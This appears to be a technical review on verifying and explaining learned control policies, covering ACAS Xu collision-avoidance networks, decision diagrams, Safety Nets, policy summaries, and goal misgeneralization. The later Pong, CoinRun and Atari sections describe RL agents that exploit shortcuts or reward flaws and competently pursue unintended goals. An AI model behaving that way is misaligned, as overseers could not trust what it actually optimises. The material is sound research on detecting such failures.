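One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching at high speed. The solver found no violation in any of the 42 networks to which this property applies. Another property requires that, if vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network either repeat that advisory or advise "clear of conflict". The solver found a counterexample, an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of the same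 fault. The solver ran out of time on a third property, that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. Its arithmetic also involves rounding, so Katz and colleagues do not claim that its proofs are completely reliable.

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, used the property about the approaching intruder to show how a proved error bound can extend a result about an account to the policy itself. They trained a smaller copy of each of 27 networks, with two layers of ten neurons instead of six layers of 50. They then merged each original and its copy into one network that outputs the difference between the two. By analysing this merged network over the whole input region, they obtained a limit ε on that difference. If the copy satisfies the property by a margin of more than ε, the original must satisfy it too.

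The method worked for 18 of the 27 networks. For the other nine, the margin was too small to give an answer, and direct checks showed that six of those original networks satisfied the property and three did not. Verifying a copy took at most 1.3 seconds, while verifying an original took up to 504 seconds. However, finding ε requires an analysis that includes the original network, so the time saving is clearest when engineers can use one ε to check many properties.

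These properties are all open-loop, meaning that each concerns the network's output for a single input. They do not cover what happens after the drone starts to turn. Collision avoidance is a closed-loop problem. Each advisory changes the drone's path, and the new position changes the next input, until the aircraft have passed each other or collided.

### Searching backwards from a collision

*Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* introduced closed-loop test problems for the networks. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted a proof over the full range of speeds and approach angles.

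Bak and Tran made the task as easy as possible for the system. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship's speed is also constant, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory exactly and at once. If a system is unsafe under these assumptions, there is no good reason to think it is safe in real encounters, which are harder. They counted a collision when the aircraft were within 500 feet horizontally and had no vertical separation, and they checked for one every second.

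The researchers started from the collisions and worked backward. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 small sets according to position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were closing vertically. For each set, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under a given advisory. They then ran the networks on those earlier states, with the inputs rounded to a grid, and kept only the states in which a network would have given that advisory. They repeated this second by second. If a chain reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it described a complete route from a normal start to a collision. If every chain ended before reaching such a state, the system with rounded inputs was safe.

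The search usually found collisions within a minute, and the same collisions occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the scenarios on the original networks without rounding. In one, the ownship was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

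Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with a fast ownship. They proved the system safe for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. These speeds start at 1,097 km/h, faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the result would not cover most drones. They found another collision for speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs before passing them to the network, but engineers could build that rounding into the drone.

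Random testing did much worse at finding these cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft stayed at the same height, and found about 1,700 collisions, or one in 88,000 runs. Another 150 million runs, in which the aircraft started with vertical separation and gradually lost it, produced about seven collisions, or one in 21 million. The ownship never flew faster than 343 feet per second in these collisions, but the backward search found one of the same kind at 964 feet per second. Engineers relying on random runs would have concluded that only slow drones were at risk.

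The search tested the networks, so it does not show whether the tables would have avoided the same collisions. In one case, a slow ownship began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range and still could not avoid the collision. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range. The short range may be a fault in the original design that even a perfect copy of the tables would also have.

### An exact copy that nobody can read

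Boniol and colleagues convert each table, without approximation, into binary decision diagrams. These resemble decision trees but merge identical branches, so many paths can share the same later questions. Each question is about one bit of the state.

Building a diagram starts with numbering the grid values of each input and writing the numbers in binary, which takes 30 digits for a complete state. The numbers are written in Gray code, a form of binary in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one digit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so giving them similar codes makes more branches identical. Software then searches for an order of questions that keeps the diagram small. For the table with "strong right" as the previous advisory, this search reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The five diagrams together take about 12 MB, compared with 4.7 GB for the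 tables.

Boniol and colleagues checked that the regions for the five advisories never overlap and together cover every state. They also generated a program from the diagrams and found that its output matched every entry in the tables. On the grid, the disagreement rate is therefore zero, and anything they prove about the advice in the diagrams is also true of the advice in the tables.

Boniol and colleagues used the diagrams to test the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had formulated for the networks. Five of the properties hold for all five tables, and a sixth holds for the one table to which it applies. The other four each fail for at least two tables. Boniol and colleagues conclude that the tables violate several properties that earlier work had verified on networks.

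That contradiction is weaker than it looks. One of the four properties requires a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues proved it only for a network with no previous turn. It holds in the corresponding table but fails in the tables where the drone is already turning right. Nobody had proved the second, the property about strong turns, because their solver ran out of time on it. The last two concern the score for "clear of conflict", and one of them had failed in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The diagrams contain no scores, so Boniol and colleagues must have translated both properties into statements about advisories.

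When a table violates a property, either the table gives bad advice or the property is badly written, and an exact copy of the table isn't enough to tell which. Katz and colleagues had to make the same judgement about the property that failed in 35 networks, and decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable.

The diagrams are small partly because they leave out the costs. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their version cannot handle several intruders at once, because ACAS Xu compares costs across intruders before it chooses an advisory. They estimate that including the costs would take about 15 more binary digits and make the diagrams much larger. Julian and colleagues' description of the earlier system implies that, without the costs, the system also cannot weigh several likely states when its sensors are uncertain. Nor can it apply "online costs", which are adjustments that designers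 make to the costs just before use, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. A diagram can therefore match every advisory in the table and still differ from what the complete system would do in flight.

The description is exact, but that does not make the policy readable. An engineer who spent ten seconds on each of the 483,638 nodes would need about 1,340 hours, or eight months of full-time work, to get through one diagram. Most individual questions, such as whether the fourth digit of the intruder's heading is a one, also mean little on their own. Software can check the diagram, which is enough for some purposes. For example, Boniol and colleagues verified in all five tables that the system advises "clear of conflict" when a slower intruder is following from behind at a distance of at least 8,500 feet. A reviewer can understand that property without reading the diagram,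 but someone has to think of it before software can check it.

### Safety Nets

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed a Safety Net, which keeps the network and adds pieces of the table to correct it. The study divided the inputs into boxes and used formal tools to check whether the network's advice in each box was consistent with the table's. Where the tools could not confirm this, the system stored the table entries for that box and used them instead of the network. The study covered only τ = 0 and one fixed speed for each aircraft. A shield also overrides a policy's choices, but it does so to enforce a safety rule, not to reproduce a table.

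In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built open-source versions for two simplified systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong.

| System | Grid points | Network correct | Points left to the table | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.15 million | 99.65% | about 7,500 | 4.76 MiB |
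| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | about 814,000 | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is. A worse network only makes the stored part larger. Engineers therefore no longer have to argue that the remaining errors are harmless, as they would if the system matched the table only on average.

The guarantee covers less than the 2021 version in one respect, because Christensen and colleagues checked only the grid points, while Damour and colleagues checked whole boxes, including the space between points. The system therefore has to round each real state to the nearest grid point before it chooses an advisory. Christensen and colleagues also trained the final networks to pick the best advisory without learning the scores, so these Safety Nets, like the decision diagrams, cannot combine scores across intruders.

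HCAS is also far simpler than ACAS Xu. Both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, so HCAS cannot represent a slow drone and a fast intruder, a combination that appears in many of the collisions Bak and Tran report. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full system would have about 1.2 billion states for each network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They warn against using their sizes to predict the size of a certified product.

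### From complete tables to safe outcomes

Decision diagrams and Safety Nets both establish that a drone will do what the table prescribes, but not that doing so is safe. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the table itself led to a near mid-air collision in about 1.5 of every 10,000 encounters. Some of these may have been unavoidable, since no turn can help two aircraft that are already too close and flying straight at each other. The table's designers also weighed collisions against unnecessary alerts, and a policy with the best average score can still give bad advice in particular states.

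To show that an entry in the table is safe, engineers have to combine it with a model of how aircraft move. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) does this for the wider ACAS X family. It uses a hybrid system, which is a mathematical model that combines discrete decisions, such as a change of advisory, with continuous motion. For each advisory, it identifies a safe region, the positions and directions of flight in which following the advisory will prevent a collision, provided that the aircraft behave as the model assumes. A table entry that gives an advisory outside its safe region needs another justification.

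Such an analysis links actions to outcomes, which the tables do not, and engineers can redo it for a different response time or a manoeuvring intruder without changing the tables. Bak and Tran's backward search could serve the same purpose. It only requires a controller that gives a definite output for each of a finite number of inputs, so engineers could run it on the tables themselves. Any collision it found there would reveal a fault in the design, which every exact copy of the tables would share.

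## Policy summaries: showing people the most important states

The ACAS Xu tables give an advisory for every state, but nobody could read them all. A policy summary, such as five short clips of an agent at work, is easy to watch but covers only a tiny fraction of the states the agent may meet. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced an algorithm of the same name that has become the standard way to choose the clips.

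### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses its clips

The algorithm runs the trained agent in a simulator and gives each state an importance score:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The score is the gap in value between the best and the worst action, according to the agent's value function. The algorithm keeps the k states with the highest scores. Once the summary has k states, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one only if it scores higher. Viewers see each chosen state in a clip that includes the steps just before and after it. A minimum gap between chosen states keeps the clips from overlapping. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, drawn from 50 simulated games.

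Suppose the delivery robot now works in a larger building with a lift, and can wait as well as move left or right. It meets five states in this order, and its value function gives these estimates:

| State | Left | Right | Wait | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Lift about to leave | 2 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Beside the stairs, alone | −10 | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Beside the stairs, person approaching | −10 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
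| Wet floor ahead | 5 | 7 | 6 | 2 |

The summary has room for two clips, and the corridor and the lift fill it first. The first stairs scene then replaces the corridor, and the second replaces the lift. The wet floor scores too low to be included, so viewers see only the two stairs scenes.

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV reduces this repetition by comparing each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. The second stairs scene scores one point lower than the first, so it is left out and the lift keeps its place. The order in which the robot meets the scenes still matters. If it had met both stairs scenes first, they would have filled both places, and the lift could not have replaced either.

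The formula also affects which states viewers see. Amir and Amir acknowledge that when an agent has many actions, the worst may be irrelevant because no agent would consider it. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, therefore use the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. In the example, that gap is 5 for the lift and 1 everywhere else. The stairs score no higher than an open corridor, because waiting beside them is almost as good as moving away. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) goes beyond value gaps, aiming to show an agent's limitations as well as its capabilities.

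### What viewers learned from the clips

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people recruited online watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play for them, earning a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training.

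In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than the basic version on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. The odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high, and viewers often mentioned a clip in which the weaker agent was eaten. The two versions did not differ significantly on the other pairs.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On the pair where HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips, people who watched its summaries were no more confident than the other participants. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

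HIGHLIGHTS summarises each agent separately, so two good agents can produce similar clips even if they behave differently elsewhere. Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for the differences. One agent controls the simulator, and at each step the algorithm checks what the other would have done. If the two actions differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the simulator returns to the point where they split. The algorithm ranks these splits by how much the two end states differ in value, using both agents' value functions, and shows the top five. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed.

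Amitai and Amir showed 74 people summaries of three agents playing Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw disagreement summaries picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries. Some HIGHLIGHTS viewers thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one of its five clips showed the frog hopping about between logs.

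In a second study, 45 people compared agents driving on a simulated highway, with mixed results. The disagreement summaries did significantly better on one pair of agents, but they could also mislead. In some clips, an agent trained to keep its distance had no traffic in its lane, so it drove fast and seemed less considerate than it was.

### How people fill in the gaps

Viewers have to predict what the agent does in states the summary omits. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied two ways of doing this. A viewer can expect the agent to act as it did in the most similar state shown, or infer the agent's goal and predict the actions that would achieve it. The researchers built one kind of summary for each approach and showed them to 147 people, who each predicted nine actions in new states. The two tasks were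 simulated HIV treatment, with the drug names disguised, and moving around a grid of coloured tiles.

| Task | Summary built for copying | Summary built for inferring goals | Random guessing | Computer reader with matching summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% | 33% | 25% | 67–78% |
| Coloured grid | 38% | 37% | 20% | 78–100% |

In the HIV task, 78% of people described some form of copying, and they did better with the summary built for copying. On the grid, the type of summary made no difference, but people who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying. Some people also used the wrong features. They thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that it navigated only by colour.

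If a reviewer relies on a summary, the reviewer's guesses become part of the description of the policy. In this study, people's guesses were wrong more than half the time. Because Lage and colleagues chose the test states to make each action equally common, these figures are not error rates for ordinary runs. But if the disagreement rate were near 55%, the bound Hε would exceed 1 after two steps.

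### Adding priorities and risks

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) adds information about expected rewards to policy summaries. The agent learns a separate value function for each part of the reward, such as speeding up or changing lanes, and chooses actions based on their total. For each state that HIGHLIGHTS selects, viewers see a still image and a bar chart of the separate values.

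In two user studies, one with highway driving and one with Pac-Man, people had to work out the agents' priorities. The bar charts helped more than the choice of states did. Choosing states with HIGHLIGHTS helped in Pac-Man, and combining it with the bar charts was useful when the agents' priorities differed only slightly.

The charts can only show the parts of the reward that the designers separated. The highway agents lost three points for a crash, but their charts had bars only for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. A goal that the designers had not thought of would have no bar either. Researchers have used Pong and Ms. Pac-Man to test a harder question, whether people can identify an agent's goal from an explanation at all.

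*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarises a policy as a graph with explicit risk estimates. Each node is a group of similar states with a short English label, and each arrow is an action with its probability of leading to another group. Two extra networks estimate future reward and the future cost of safety violations. Because these networks are separate from the policy, they can reveal a danger that the agent's own value function misses, but only if their training data included violations.

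The researchers tested the graphs on agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with their actions. Some agents had an added safety mechanism. In total, 270 people answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

| Explanation | Correct answers, agents without safety mechanism | Correct answers, agents with safety mechanism |
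|---|---|---|
| Risk and reward estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Most of the benefit came from the graph, and the risk estimates added only a little. The graphs were also less faithful than these scores might suggest. They correctly predicted 63% of actions for an agent that was not under attack, 43% for the same agent under attack, and only 32–34% for the three agents with safety mechanisms. People therefore answered most accurately about the agents whose graphs were least faithful.

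According to the paper's introduction, the error in the risk estimates was below 33.5%, but in the detailed results this is true of only one of the five agents. For the other four, the error was between 43% and 63%.

Averaging can hide risks too, because xSRL gives each group of states the average risk of its members. If 99 states have a risk of 0.01 and one has a risk of 0.9, the group's risk is about 0.02.

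### Summaries in words

A written summary can draw on far more runs than anyone would watch. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) recorded 50 runs of each agent in small grid worlds, used fixed rules to turn every observation and action into a sentence, and asked a language model to describe the agent's behaviour. The model wrote ten summaries, and the researchers kept the one that ranked fifth in closeness to the average of all ten, to balance general statements against specific ones. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer games by having the model summarise parts of the record and then summarise those summaries.

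Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos. But when participants had to match a summary to the right agent, the text and video groups did not differ significantly in accuracy on any of three questions. The text group was significantly more confident on one of them.

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning also watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. On average, the language model's text covered 81% of their points, and the students judged 82% of its points correct, with half credit for partial matches. The text therefore resembled what an expert would notice in a short video, but these scores provide little evidence about behaviour that the video did not contain.

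The text can also sound more certain than the data allow. One summary says that an agent "consistently avoids lava". Even if the agent never touched lava in the 50 recorded runs, the true rate could be as high as 6% by the rule of three. The researchers' insights about another agent, which had to unlock a door, include near-maximal rewards and no failures, but that agent failed in 7% of 500 test runs.

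A decision tree can make the language model's explanations more faithful to the policy. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* distills the policy into a tree and gives the language model the branch that applies in the current state. One test used a search-and-rescue agent that explored every room before clearing any rubble. In the test states, exploring and rescuing called for the same next move. Given only raw records of states and actions, the language model described the agent as trying to rescue people, and misidentified the agent's strategy in all 20 cases. With the tree's branch, it identified the strategy correctly in 90% of cases but the specific goal in only 35%. A language model may therefore fill gaps in the evidence with the expected goal, which is a serious weakness when checking whether an agent learned the wrong goal.

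Readers may not catch such errors. In a study with 29 participants, the tree-based explanations helped people predict the agent's next action about as well as an expert's explanations, but participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained made-up information. Admoni (2026), in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, warns that fluent explanations can give "a false sense of understanding", and that their faithfulness becomes harder to judge as they become more abstract.

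### Dangers that never reach the summary

A summary can only show what happened in the simulator. If a situation arises once in 100,000 runs, the chance that it appears in 1,000 simulated runs is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. In the 50 games that Amir and Amir used, the chance would be 0.05%. Engineers would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fleet that made a million deliveries a year would meet it about ten times in that year.

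Even if the situation appears, it may score too low to be included. In the example, suppose the robot loses 10 points if it drives onto the wet floor, because it slides into a glass door. The robot never encountered a wet floor in training, so it treats the floor as dry and gives the state an importance of 2.

Correcting the robot's estimates would not solve the problem. A Q-value is the expected return from taking one action and then following the usual policy, which here means driving on. Suppose the floor takes five steps to dry. Going right is then worth −10, waiting one step first is worth −11, and going left first is worth −12. The importance is still 2, because the robot ends up on the wet floor whichever action it takes now. The score can therefore miss the mistakes that a policy makes most reliably.

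Amir and Amir note that a weak agent may fail to identify important states, and suggest combining the scores of several agents. That would help here if one of the other agents had learned to wait. For an agent that waits until the floor is dry, waiting is worth −5 + 7 = 2 and driving on is worth −10, so the wet floor scores 12. A simpler precaution is to show every simulated run that ended in a collision, regardless of its importance scores.

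### Modest claims that summaries can support

Nobody designed policy summaries to prove safety. Amir and Amir wanted to help people choose between agents and decide how much autonomy to give them, and they compare their summaries to the videos sports scouts make of players. In *Summarizing agent strategies*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne describe summarisation as a collaboration between agents and people. The user studies support the claim that summaries help people choose between agents. The evidence that they help people trust an agent to the right degree is weaker, because viewers' confidence often did not match their accuracy.

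In a safety case, summaries are most useful for finding hazards to test. A clip of the robot rolling towards the stairs disproves the claim that it never does so in the simulator, while a clip of it turning away shows only that it turned away once. If a summary shows a close call near the stairs, engineers can run extra trials from nearby positions. The safety case would then use the trials as evidence and cite the summary as the reason for the choice of starting positions.

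Researchers can also search for hazards more actively. Shefin and colleagues used their graph to find high-risk states and attacked the agent there. Attacking half the time reduced the agent's safety score by about 72%. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay, in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, train a second agent to control the environment against the policy, which produces an approximate worst-case scenario. They prove that finding the exact worst case is computationally hard, so a search may find no accident even when one is possible.

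Disagreement summaries could help when engineers update a policy that is already in use. The engineers could run the old and new versions together and review the situations where the choice between them mattered most. A safety case could then claim that the team had examined the largest differences found in a stated number of runs, but the five clips reviewers watch would not show how common such differences are.

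## Pong and Ms. Pac-Man: whether a description reveals what the agent pursues

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen and try to hit a ball past the other player. In the Atari version, the computer controls one of the paddles, and reinforcement learning agents easily learn to beat it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that their agents did this while largely ignoring the ball. The agents chose where to move based on the position of the opponent's paddle, which could not be detected from their scores.

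### How an extracted rule exposed the shortcut

The shortcut works because the game's code keeps moving the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights over 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent that copies the height of the opponent's paddle is therefore nearly always in the right place to return the ball. The paddle may be a more reliable guide than the ball itself, because the ball flickers on the screen.

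This finding comes from SCoBots, short for successive concept bottleneck agents, which choose an action in three steps. The first step lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and size. In most of the experiments this list came from the game's memory, so the researchers did not have to solve the problem of recognising objects in images. The second step applies fixed functions to the list to compute relations, such as an object's speed or the vertical distance between two objects. In the third step, a small neural network uses these quantities to choose an action. An algorithm called VIPER then distils that network into a decision tree. The word "bottleneck" means that every decision has to pass through quantities that a person can name.

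The researchers traced the branch of the tree that led to the agent's action at one moment in a game of Pong, and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. Because a single branch is only suggestive, they then tested the agents on an altered game in which the opponent still plays but is invisible. Both the SCoBots and ordinary networks that learn directly from pixels fell to the level of random play.

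Importance maps had not revealed the problem. These maps highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's choice. For the pixel-based agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a sensible player. The maps show where the influential pixels are but not how the network uses them. They may be more informative when the candidate objects move independently. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in a custom version of Pong with two balls, agents interacted most with the ball that had received the most attention.

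Delfosse and colleagues corrected the SCoBots in two ways. First, they deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agents without it. These agents could play against an invisible opponent, and on ordinary Pong they did as well as before, winning by 17.5 points on average compared with 17.2. Second, they added a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, after which the agents no longer relied on the opponent.

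Deleting a feature is a good correction for an agent that will be retrained, but a serious mistake in a description of an existing one. Suppose engineers fit a tree to a network that follows the opponent's paddle, and leave the paddle out of the tree's features because it seems irrelevant. The fitting procedure will use the ball's height instead, since the ball and the paddle are almost always at the same height. The tree will then agree with the network nearly all the time but wrongly describe it as following the ball.

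### Two rule sets with almost the same fidelity

A small example shows why measuring fidelity cannot reveal this error. Under the "ball rules", the agent moves up if the ball is above the middle of its paddle and down if the ball is below. The "paddle rules" are the same but use the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Suppose the real network follows the paddle rules exactly. The table gives heights in pixels from the bottom of the screen.

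| Situation | Agent's paddle | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Ball rules | Paddle rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 100 | 60 | 62 | Down | Down |
| Ordinary play, already in position | 61 | 60 | 62 | Down | Up |
| Opponent has stopped moving | 100 | 60 | 150 | Down | Up |

In ordinary play the ball and the opponent's paddle are a pixel or two apart, and the two sets of rules disagree only when the agent's paddle is between them. These disagreements hardly matter, because the agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall and will hit the ball either way. If they occur in 2% of states, the ball rules have a fidelity of 98% and the paddle rules 100%. Real trees seldom match a network perfectly, so engineers might well see 97% for one and 98% for the other. If they had thought only of the ball rules, they would see a single high score and probably not look for other rules.

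Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. In any state where two accounts give the same action, either both match the network or neither does. It follows that, on any set of test states,

|fidelity of A − fidelity of B| ≤ share of states in which A and B disagree

If the ball rules and the paddle rules disagree in 2% of states, their overall fidelity scores can differ by at most two percentage points, even over a million states. In the states where they disagree, fidelity in this example is 0% for the ball rules and 100% for the paddle rules. A safety case that relies on an agent's goal should therefore name the rival goals that would also explain the training behaviour, and report fidelity in the states where those goals predict different actions.

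Ordinary recordings may contain a few such states. In Pong, though, the result in these states depends on differences of a pixel or two, and a slight delay in the network's response could reverse it. The third row of the table gives a much clearer test, but someone has to change the game to run it, just as the delivery robot had to be tried in a second building.

### Earlier demonstrations of goal misgeneralization

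*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. Its best-known agent learned to play CoinRun, a platform game in which it had to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In another experiment, an agent that earned rewards only for opening chests learned to hoard keys, because keys had been scarce in training.

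Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test levels. Those were the only training levels in which going right and going to the coin could lead to different rewards.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition, under which behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the network represents the goal. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour in training. One of the paper's agents closely parallels the Pong players. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, although it could observe its losses.

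Shah and colleagues also show why a declared range should include the length of a run. In a simple grid game, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on runs of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them, so shields were always worth collecting. In runs of 200 steps, these agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

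Both papers distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of ability. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck; it failed without pursuing another goal. A low score alone could mean either, so *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scores its agents on the suspected wrong goal, in levels where the two goals differ. The agents did well on it, although it had played no part in their training. The equivalent test in Pong would be to stop the opponent's paddle and measure how closely the agent stays level with it.

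A policy summary that relies on an agent's value estimates, as HIGHLIGHTS does, could suggest a goal that the policy does not pursue. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent learned to estimate the value of each state as well as how to act, and its estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. The policy, however, did not aim for the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 trials.

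### Simplified Atari games

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar shortcuts across 17 Atari games. Most earlier tests made games harder, so a lower score might only have meant the new version was too difficult. This study mainly made games easier, or changed details that should not matter, by overwriting values in the game's memory. In the modified Pong, the opponent's paddle stops whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This is a better test of the pixel-based agents than an invisible opponent, because all the objects remain visible.

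The table gives scores before and after five such changes for agents trained with three common algorithms. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
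| Breakout: paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |

When Pong was changed, the DQN and PPO agents went from winning almost every point to losing most of them. The IMPALA agent was weaker at the original game, but its performance barely dropped after the change, so agents don't inevitably learn the shortcut. An engineer who looked only at scores on the original game would have picked the DQN or PPO agent.

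For comparison, about 130 people who were not expert players each learned one of 15 games and then played an altered version. Their scores rose in 13 games, fell slightly in one and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because everyone played the altered version last. Beginners also have more room to improve than an agent that already beats its opponent by 19 points, but neither this nor practice explains why the agents' scores collapsed.

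The paper's title claims more than these scores support, and the collapses do not all have the same cause. In Breakout, the agents may just have failed to recognise a red ball. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child, but punching monkeys earns more points. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues had already seen in their extracted tree that an agent stayed on the bottom floor and punched. That strategy earns nothing once the monkeys are gone. This agent learned what the reward encouraged, so the fault lies in the reward, not in how the agent generalised. With an extra reward for approaching the child, the SCoBots completed the level. The Seaquest result is similarly hard to interpret, because removing the enemies also removes a source of points.

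Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so researchers can change the rules in a few lines of code. Agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again lost performance under most changes. The paper cautions that some changes alter the objective or the best strategy, so they are poor tests of generalisation. For a safety case, engineers can avoid much of this ambiguity if, before running the test, they write down how they expect the agent to behave under each candidate goal.

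### Choosing the features

SCoBots lost about 20% of their performance overall, the least of any agent in the study by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues. Colour changes barely affected the agents that worked from lists of objects, but most gameplay changes did affect them. A readable set of features therefore makes shortcuts easier to find but does not prevent them.

The form of the features matters as well as the choice of objects. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on object positions measured either from a fixed corner of the screen or from the player's own character. On altered Atari games, agents lost 30% of their performance with the first kind of measurement and 4% with the second. Measuring from the player's character would not remove the Pong shortcut, though, because the shortcut uses exactly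 such a feature, the opponent's height relative to the agent's paddle.

The features a tree is given also limit what it can express. When Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues removed the computed relations and kept only objects' basic properties, the decision trees did worse in six of nine games, while the neural versions did clearly worse in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree that compares one number at a time needs many branches to approximate it. A tree fitted with the wrong features can therefore be both large and misleading.

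Engineers also cannot safely guess which feature an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had apparently learned the colour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports a much larger experiment of this kind, in which shape usually mattered more than colour.

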